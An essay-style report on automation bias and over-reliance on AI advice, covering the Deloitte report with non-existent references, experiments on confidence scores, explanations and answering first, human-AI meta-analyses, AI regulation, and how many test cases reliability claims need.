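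In October the department published a corrected version. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI language model, which the original had not mentioned. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm did not say publicly at the time whether the model had caused the errors.

The department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. If that is true, the conclusions did not depend on the missing sources, and it is unclear why the report cited them. Rudge pointed out the new version sometimes replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not come from any particular source.

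The officials who received the report had Deloitte's name on the cover as a sign that somebody had checked it, but nobody had checked carefully enough to find that it cited a book that did not exist. At four minutes per reference, checking a report with 150 references takes ten hours, which is very little for a contract of this size. Rudge could find the first error even faster because he knew his colleague's work. Earlier disclosure that a language model had worked on the text might also have helped, by giving officials a specific reason to look up the references.

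### How often staff check

Deloitte's client was unusual mainly because an outsider noticed the problem. For a study published in 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Ryser and colleagues cite the study's findings that 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy and that more than half reported mistakes at work as a result. They also cite an index by the consultancy EY, in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI produced. KPMG and EY both sell advice on using AI, so both benefit if companies believe they need help.

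The 66% is a share of people, not of answers. An employee who checks every figure in a contract but not a suggested meeting title still counts as having relied on AI without checking. That may be sensible, because a bad title does little harm and she can see whether it is bad.

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in late 2024 and early 2025. Among users, 49% said false answers had not changed their trust, 20% said their trust had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly. Of those who had noticed false answers, 58% said they had recognised them mainly by their poor quality. People who spot errors this way will miss the well-written ones and underestimate how many there are.

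One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. It is sensible to rely on the assistant more when mistakes matter less, but the participant described this in terms that confuse it with how often the assistant is right, which does not depend on the stakes.

*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports the most recent figures, from November 2026. In a survey of British business leaders by GWI, a market-research company, 81% used AI every day, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Just under four in ten said work had to be redone, and 35% reported customer complaints. GWI sells survey data, so it could benefit from doubts about AI-generated insights.

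The 56% figure depends on how many decisions each leader made, so it does not by itself show that the AI is very unreliable. Someone who makes 40 major decisions with AI, each with a 2% chance of resting on a wrong insight, has about a 55% chance of at least one mistake. Interpreting the figure also requires a comparison with decisions based on advice from colleagues or consultants, who are sometimes wrong too.

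All these surveys rely on self-reports. METR's screen recordings are better evidence of what people do, and they show that developers in the 2025 trial spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Those developers knew their code well and had to meet strict project standards. An employer could measure checking among office staff by adding a few known errors to AI-written drafts and counting how many the staff miss, provided that someone removes the missed errors before the drafts go out.

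### Using one AI to check another

Some leaders in GWI's survey use a second AI to check the first. This can work well when the second AI has evidence to check against. Steyvers and colleagues gave a model the correct answers to trivia questions and asked it whether another model's answers meant the same thing. Its judgements matched those of human scorers on 97% of questions.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro was a harder test. An automated filter first picked out 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then examined these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Experienced engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken. The agents could run the tests and inspect the project's files, so they did not have to rely on how plausible a task looked, but they were still less likely than the engineers to notice tests that checked too little. Because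 the close reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had picked out, they could not show how many broken ones it had missed.

A second model that only reads the first one's answer may share its mistakes. Suppose a report contains 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. If it catches 80% of the false statements, it will flag 125 statements and miss 20 errors. A person then has to look into 125 statements instead of 1,000. But if both models have learned the same falsehoods, and these account for half of the errors, the checker may catch only 40 errors and miss 60. It will then flag only 85 statements, so the report will look more accurate than in the first case.

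Buying the checker from a different company reduces this risk but does not remove it. OpenAI found that its own models and those from Anthropic and Google had all seen some of the problems or solutions in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark during training. Rival companies evidently train on some of the same public material, so their models could pick up the same errors from it. The image-recognition networks that researchers compared in 2020 also tended to fail on the same pictures.

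A checker with access to library catalogues and court records could have searched for each book and quotation cited in Deloitte's report and flagged those it could not find. One that had only the report's text might have accepted a plausible title attributed to a real professor. Even with the catalogues and records, a checker would need to read each source to find out whether it supported the claim, and a person would still have to decide what to do about unsupported claims.

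## Confidence scores, explanations and asking people to answer first

Anyone who gets advice from an AI system has to decide, case by case, whether to follow it. Designers have tried to improve that decision by showing how confident the system is, explaining its answer, withholding the advice until the person has answered, and warning about the system's weaknesses. Researchers have tested all these methods, mostly on volunteers doing short online tasks.

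### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of ten recommendations that a system scores at 80%, eight should be correct. If only six are, the system is overconfident.

A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose a system is right on seven of ten cases and gives all ten a score of 70%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help the user find the three wrong answers. A second system is also right on seven and also calibrated, but it scores five cases at 100% and gets all five right, and scores the other five at 40% and gets two right. A user who would get 60% of each group right on her own can follow the second system on the first five cases and ignore it on the rest, for an average of eight correct answers. With the first system, she can do no better than follow it every time and get seven.

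In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles, whereas people working alone in a pilot study had got about 26% right.

On eight puzzles, the AI was either right and confident or wrong and hesitant, so its confidence label fitted its answer. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven others, the AI was confidently wrong or hesitantly right, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Confident wrong answers led more people to abandon a correct answer, although most kept it. Hesitant right answers had a larger effect, because most people who started with a wrong answer kept it.

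Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" in a stricter sense than the usual statistical one. If a system gives ten answers a score of 80% and two are wrong, its scores are calibrated in the usual sense, but this experiment would count those two errors as miscalibrated. No real system can mark all of its errors as doubtful, so the 20-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to what a buyer should expect. The two groups also contained different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty.

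In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in the usual sense. In one task, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the model reduced the average gap between its scores and the true frequencies from about 9 percentage points to under 1 for rain, and from about 6 to under 1 for loans. People's decisions followed the calibrated scores about as closely as the uncalibrated ones, and their trust ratings did not differ.

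The researchers then adjusted the calibrated scores for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. By the study's formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, so the display has to show about 90% when the calibrated score is 79%. In both tasks, decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely with the adjusted scores than with plain calibrated ones, but reported trust still did not change.

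That shows greater reliance but not necessarily better decisions. The adjusted scores are also no longer accurate, so a user who kept a tally would find that advice marked 90% was wrong about a fifth of the time.

The two studies are compatible. Fregosi and colleagues varied whether confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Nizri and colleagues mostly shifted the scores by a few points and barely changed how they ranked the cases, so users had little reason to decide differently. An organisation choosing a system should therefore check how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether they are calibrated on average.

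### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to let the user spot bad reasoning and reject the answer based on it. In many studies, people given explained advice did better than people alone, but this doesn't confirm that explanations work that way. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much better than the people, who could therefore have improved just by following its advice. In one study, people alone detected fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the AI with 87%, and people helped by the AI with 75%.

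In such a task, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. Suppose an explanation leads people to accept ten more of every 100 right answers and ten more of every 100 wrong ones. If the AI is right 87% of the time and each question has two possible answers, accuracy rises by 7.4 points (8.7 − 1.3), although people are no better at telling good advice from bad.

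Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by using an AI about as accurate as their participants. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the answer. In every condition, people with AI help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

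*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a good account of when explanations do help. A person can accept the advice, check it, or do the task alone. Accepting takes no effort, so people will check only if checking is easy enough and a correct answer is worth enough to them. In many earlier experiments, checking was not easy. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage of text could take as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question.

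They tested this account in five studies, with 731 people in total, by asking participants to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Mazes suit the purpose because following a suggested route until it hits a wall is much easier than finding a route. Explanations reduced the rate at which people accepted wrong answers on harder mazes, where the explanations saved more work, but not on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow and higher pay for correct answers each reduced the rate further.

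An insurance clerk might need ten minutes to assess a claim. If the software recommends rejecting it because the policy expired on 3 March, she can check the date in 20 seconds. If the software instead lists the claimant's age, postcode and claims history as the three most influential factors, she can't tell whether the recommendation is right without assessing the claim herself, even if the list accurately describes how the software works.

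Professionals have similar difficulties. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations can make a system more acceptable but often do not improve accuracy. Both very technical and simplistic explanations could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. They recommend explanations that prompt people to check the advice independently. This fits the maze results, provided checking is easy enough for people to do it.

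### Asking people to answer first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) started from the idea that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a general sign that the system is competent. They borrowed a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, which interrupt a doctor's habitual thinking.

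In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

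| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People followed the AI's wrong advice 64% of the time when they saw it immediately, and 48% of the time with a forcing function. Even with a forcing function, they did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that the forcing functions also made people reject some correct advice. The table suggests that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to about 67%.

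A forcing function would therefore lower overall accuracy if the AI were accurate enough. If it always raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by five where the AI was right, the net effect would be negative once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. These are rough figures from one task, and an organisation might accept the loss if following wrong advice did much more damage than rejecting correct advice.

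Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so their experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

A later experiment got the opposite result. For *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of them. Of the 298 people who finished, about half saw the AI's prediction immediately and the rest made their own first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI's wrong predictions significantly more often. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about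 a case were more open to the AI's prediction.

Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. In the meal experiment, the AI made mistakes by overlooking an ingredient that was visible in the picture, so someone who had already looked for it had a good reason to reject the advice. The student records contained no such clear sign of an error, so a participant who saw average grades and some unpaid fees could only weigh one uncertain impression against another. Spillner and colleagues also offered no bonus for accuracy, and their AI made only four mistakes, so the result could depend on the particular students it got wrong.

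Other evidence on answering first is also mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often. Radiologists in the Swedish mammography trial also read each image first, but the trial did not test that step separately.

### Why trust ratings and reliance disagree

Spillner and colleagues also compared participants' answers to a trust questionnaire with how often they agreed with the AI. The correlation was 0.25, so differences in stated trust accounted for only about 6% of the differences in agreement.

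One reason is that people can agree with an AI without relying on it, as with the vehicle images described at the start. One participant might match the AI on 13 of the 15 students from the beginning and never switch, while another starts with eight matches and switches to the AI's answer three times, ending with 11. The first participant agrees with the AI more often but has relied on it less.

The two-step workflow lets researchers see such switches. In this study, people changed their answer in 35% of cases where the AI disagreed with them. But switching correlated with stated trust no more strongly than agreement did, so people must also rely on advice for other reasons, such as doubts about their own judgement. Participants who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less than others did but relied on it just as much, perhaps because they had little knowledge of their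 own to draw on.

Explanations changed people's reported trust more than their behaviour. They raised average trust from 3.20 to 3.34 on a five-point scale among people who answered before seeing the advice, and lowered it from 3.25 to 3.09 among those who saw the advice at once. They had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong advice. A company that tested a new explanation with a satisfaction survey could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had changed how much people relied on the system.

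### Warnings about a system's limits

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lay users judge a system more accurately after learning about its weaknesses. The 418 participants, all in the UK, saw 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and other groups saw confident predictions, uncertain ones, or one of each. A final group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the skin was the same.

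The warning had small and inconsistent effects. People who received it rated individual predictions differently from those who saw no examples, but the two groups' answers to a general trust questionnaire did not differ once the researchers controlled for factors such as a general tendency to trust AI. People's judgements also did not improve over the 15 cases.

Participants had been warned that a slight change to a photograph might alter the result, but they couldn't easily tell whether this had happened to the photograph in front of them. The notice on the police report that named Robert Williams had the same weakness. It applied equally to every match, so it couldn't help a detective pick out a bad one. A warning that the system is unreliable on blurred photographs would be more useful, because a user can see whether a photograph is blurred.

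Ventura and colleagues also report that the set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far their ratings of individual predictions fell from the AI's actual performance, while the introductions they received beforehand accounted for about 3%. But much of that 31% could arise simply because the AI's accuracy differed between sets. If everyone gives an average rating of 70%, people will look perfectly calibrated if the AI is 70% accurate on their set, but will be 20 points off if it is 90% accurate. The set of cases accounted for only 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed the differences in performance only slightly.

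### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

All these methods aim to help people and AI do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see whether this happens. They compared people using AI with whichever had done better alone in the same experiment, the people or the AI. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

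*g* = (average score together − average score of the better one alone) / standard deviation of scores

Overall, people and AI together scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the two alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result would be at about the 41st percentile of results for the better one alone. The combination scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone.

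Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the comparison for generative AI such as chatbots, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 their analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 analysis, against the better one alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
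| Tasks with a choice between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| 2026 analysis, against the better one alone | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| 2026 analysis, against people alone | +0.53 | +0.45 to +0.61 |

Two tasks from one study in the 2024 analysis show why it matters whether people or the AI do better alone. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

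Both tasks left room for improvement. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People used that opportunity well with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave.

The shortfall alone does not justify removing people from decisions. The average covers very different results, and an organisation may not know in advance whether its staff or the software is better. Comparing the combination with the higher of two measured scores also makes it look slightly worse than it is, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by chance. The experiments also leave out other reasons for keeping a person involved, such as legal responsibility.

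The result for generative AI is less certain than the number of papers suggests. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out eight unusual ones shrinks the shortfall to −0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, many of the models tested are probably well behind current ones.

Better models will not necessarily close the gap. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 cases. If a reviewer correctly overrules four of its five errors but also overrules five of its 95 right answers, the final score falls to 94. As the AI's errors become rarer, the reviewer has to be more selective about overruling it to improve the result.

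Two other studies from 2026 also found this difficulty. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong. They adopted 77% of right suggestions and 61% of wrong ones. People who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 29% of the time, so more scepticism would not have helped much.

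Dividing the work between people and AI may be more promising than having a person review every answer. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain the result.

### From experiments to organisations

Participants in these experiments typically had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had a single session with about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers gave such feedback in any condition.

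Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With both explanations and feedback, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30, though the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Still, it makes sense that people can't learn which explanations to believe if they never find out which answers were right.

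How quickly people learn whether an AI system was right depends on the work. A security guard who opens a bag after an alarm knows within a minute whether the alarm was real. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for two years, or ever. Experience helps the guard judge the next alarm, but it may only make the radiologist more comfortable with the software. Romeo and Conti note that experience can reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it. Colleagues can partly make up for slow feedback by pooling their cases, if somebody records the outcomes.

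People working to quotas probably check the AI's answers less than participants in the experiments did. In the maze studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy, but an employer who counts completed cases rewards speed. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants who answered first took 16.4 minutes on average, against 13.8 for the others. A clerk with a daily target could avoid most of that delay by entering any first answer and then accepting the AI's, and the software would still record her first answer as independent.

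The consequences of a decision can encourage people either to follow an aid or to overrule it. In the melanoma clinic imagined at the start, doctors have to do paperwork only when they overrule the aid, and a better explanation on the screen would do little to offset that pressure to agree. The clinic could instead ask for a short reason whether the doctor agrees or disagrees with the aid, or never ask for one.

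Even if asking staff to answer first does not improve their decisions, it also shows how accurate they are without the AI. Managers need to know this before they can decide whether people, software or both should handle a type of case. Spillner and colleagues suggest using the two-step workflow for measuring this and the one-step workflow for everyday work. If answering first takes 19% longer, requiring it on a random fifth of cases would add about 4% to the total time. Staff would have to give their first answer before learning whether the AI's advice would follow, because otherwise they might take more care with the cases that count.

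## Rules that require organisations to check their systems

American hospitals and schools could buy sepsis alarms and weapon detectors without first testing them on their own cases. The European Union's AI Act, American guidance for banks, and international commitments on military AI are meant to tie reliance on AI more closely to evidence. Of these, only the AI Act creates new legal duties, and its duties on human oversight have not yet taken effect.

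| Rules | Whom they cover | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use those systems | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| US bank guidance on models (2026) | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Not enforceable |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | States that endorse it | Not binding |
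| UN report on autonomous weapons (2026) | Parties to a weapons convention | Not binding, though parts restate existing law |

### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The EU's 2024 AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including many in recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a targeting system like Maven.

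Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing and border control where it would be disproportionate. A close resemblance could fool both reviewers, as it could with Detroit's three sign-offs.

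Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they control its input data, they must make sure the data suits the system's purpose. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

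An organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement could matter more than the clause on automation bias. A regulator could reasonably decide that the doctors in the melanoma clinic imagined at the start, with their short appointments and extra paperwork, lacked the support to disagree with the aid.

The Act does less to make organisations test the systems they buy. Makers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, a figure buyers often lacked. But the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Article 26 also does not expressly require buyers to measure the error rate on their own cases before using the system.

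### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

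A standard could turn a vague duty of oversight into one an organisation can test, which is a reason to wait for it. But some buyers may form lasting habits before the duties begin. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempted most systems already on the market at the starting date, unless their design later changed significantly. Public authorities had until 2030 to make their existing systems comply.

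### Whether awareness reduces automation bias

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. They also think it puts too much responsibility on makers, since the setting in which people use a system can cause the bias too.

Awareness may not change behaviour much. In the skin-cancer experiment, a warning about the AI's weaknesses had small and inconsistent effects. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested training about automation bias. Trained participants followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid, but were no better at noticing problems it didn't flag. Pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, which is another reason to doubt the two-person rule for face matches.

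The duty is also hard to enforce because a regulator can inspect a training record but not a person's state of mind. Suppose a recruiter accepts 95 of a screening tool's 100 recommendations. If the tool was right about 95 of the applicants and she rejected the five wrong recommendations, she made no mistakes. If it was right about 70, she followed at least 25 wrong recommendations. Even then, a regulator would have to know what she would have decided alone to show that the tool misled her.

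An employer could find out more about how far a person overseeing an AI system relies on it by recording her answers before she sees the system's output, or by planting known errors in that output. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require either check, but the forthcoming standards could.

### Bank guidance on model risk

In 2011, two American regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance for banks on checking the models they use for tasks such as estimating whether borrowers will repay. They and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

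The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets out what the regulators consider sound practice:

- Validation normally comes before a model's first use. It relies on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get a model changed.
- A bank that uses a model for a new purpose considers further analysis and reviews its controls. If an urgent need forces it to start before validation is complete, it tells those affected about the model's limitations, and may restrict its use or monitor it more closely.
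- Monitoring continues after approval. The bank compares the model's output with what actually happened and considers changes if the errors exceed its own performance thresholds.
- An inventory records the models that the bank is using or developing.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys, even if the supplier won't disclose the code or data. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions. An inventory makes this easier, because a bank that finds an error in one data source can look up every model that depends on it.

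Even banks, which keep good records, can't fully check their predictions against outcomes. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

The new guidance is weaker than this list suggests. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act when poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The 2011 guidance asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new version leaves the timing to them. This is sensible for a minor model that rarely changes, but it also makes it easier to put off checking an important one.

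The guidance covers conventional statistical models and other non-generative AI, but excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that summarises them for a loan officer. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the excluded tools must still meet the general risk management expectations that apply to banks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

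The guidance warns against misusing a sound model, but it does not address staff's tendency to accept a model's output without checking it. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reports that bank leaders and industry observers are starting to worry about workers missing errors because the AI is usually right.

### Military commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls on them to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what a system can and can't do. One stated purpose of this training is "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration also calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life. It is not legally binding and sets no minimum amount of training or testing.

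Training in the software's limits might not have helped at Minab, where the reported failures involved old intelligence and ignored warnings. The declaration's approach suits cases like Patriot better, because the crews had not learned about the system's known tendency to misclassify tracks.

UN negotiators have worked on a separate text about lethal autonomous weapons. A December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said that states should "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It also recommended realistic testing, and training for commanders and operators. These clauses all used "should", and in *Box IV* (2026) the campaign group Stop Killer Robots urged negotiators to make them binding.

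The negotiators adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, and that it no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The clause on automation bias may have survived, since Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions and at least one delegation supported it during the talks. But without any reference to reliability, the text would give states little basis for judging whether an operator's trust in a system is warranted.

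The negotiators also ran into the difficulty that affects Article 14. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session, the chair explains that one paragraph was reworded because it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system. The new wording required only that the system's use and effects could be understood. A state can demonstrate this more easily, but it gives less assurance that the person operating the system understands it.

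The report creates no new obligations by itself, and France reminded the others that it was not a treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that even the word "must" referred only to duties that states already had. Those duties are binding, and under the laws of war they include distinguishing civilians from combatants and taking precautions in attack, whether or not armed forces use advice from software.

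Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the convention's 128 parties failed in November to agree to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Their talks will continue until 2028.

The UN text concerns weapons that can choose and attack a target without human intervention, so it is unclear how far it covers decision-support systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the wording is broad enough to include parts of a wider network simply because they can feed into such an attack. On that reading, software that proposes targets might count if it could pass them straight to an autonomous weapon, but probably would not if it only sends them to a person for approval.

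### How many test cases a claim needs

None of these rules specifies how many cases an organisation has to test. The answer depends on the error rate it wants to rule out. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the chance that it handles *n* independent cases without a mistake is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%, and for large *n* it is very close to a simple fraction:

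upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 / *n*

Suppose the maker of the vehicle-identification aid releases a much better version, which gets all 3,000 images in a test right. This supports a claim that it errs on fewer than one image in 1,000. But if only 600 of the images were taken at night, the test only supports a claim of fewer than one error in 200 night images. A unit that works mainly at night should use the second figure. To support a claim of one in 1,000 at night, the aid would have to get 3,000 night images right without an error, which would take 15,000 images in all if a fifth are taken at night.

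A single mistake raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the unit would need about 4,700 night images to show that the aid meets the one-in-1,000 standard. Requiring a perfect score would also reject good systems. An aid that errs on average once in 3,000 images comfortably meets the standard, but it has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in a 3,000-image test.

The cases also have to be independent. If the 3,000 images are video frames of 30 vehicles, and the aid tends to get all the frames of a vehicle right or all of them wrong, the test effectively has closer to 30 cases. The upper limit is then about one in ten.

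Only cases where the target is present can show how often a system misses it. To show that a weapon detector misses fewer than one weapon in 100, a tester needs to see it catch 300 in a row. At one weapon per 1,000 bags, that would take about 300,000 bags unless the tester used replicas.

### Silent trials and gradual introduction

As with a sepsis alarm, an organisation can first run an aid silently, so that its output affects no decision. If the unit photographs 200 vehicles a day, 40 of them at night, it will take 75 days to collect 3,000 night images. Staff also have to work out the right answer for each image without seeing the aid's answer. At a minute per image, the night images alone will take 50 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a system that the unit may use for years. But if the trial ends in September, the unit still won't know how well the aid works in snow.

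A silent trial also can't show how people will respond to the advice. The unit could next give the aid to randomly chosen shifts and compare their final decisions with those of the other shifts. If the aid is accurate but the shifts that have it do no better, the problem is how people use it. The Swedish mammography trial provided this kind of evidence by measuring radiologists and software together.

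If the maker updates its product every month, the unit can't test each version for 75 days, but it can run each new version overnight on the images from its silent trial. Staff may also need retraining after an update. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on the UN talks, records a call for new training when a military AI system changes.

### Monitoring and withdrawal thresholds

Conditions can change even if the software does not, so the unit has to keep checking the aid after adopting it. The unit handles about 6,000 images a month and could check a random 300 of them in five hours. An aid that errs once in 1,000 images would average 0.3 mistakes in such a sample. Suppose the unit decides to withdraw the aid if it finds three or more mistakes.

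| Aid's true error rate | Chance that a month's sample triggers withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (as claimed) | 0.4% |
| 0.3% | 6% |
| 2% | 94% |

Under this rule, the unit would rarely withdraw a good aid and would quickly detect a collapse in accuracy, but it would usually miss a tripling of the error rate. To detect that reliably, the unit could check all 6,000 images and withdraw the aid at 13 errors. This would catch a rise to 0.3% in about 91% of months, with a false alarm less than once in 100 months, but the checks would take 100 hours a month. Few organisations would do this, because they bought the aid to save work. The unit could improve the rule with less work by taking more of the sample from the conditions in which the aid is weakest.

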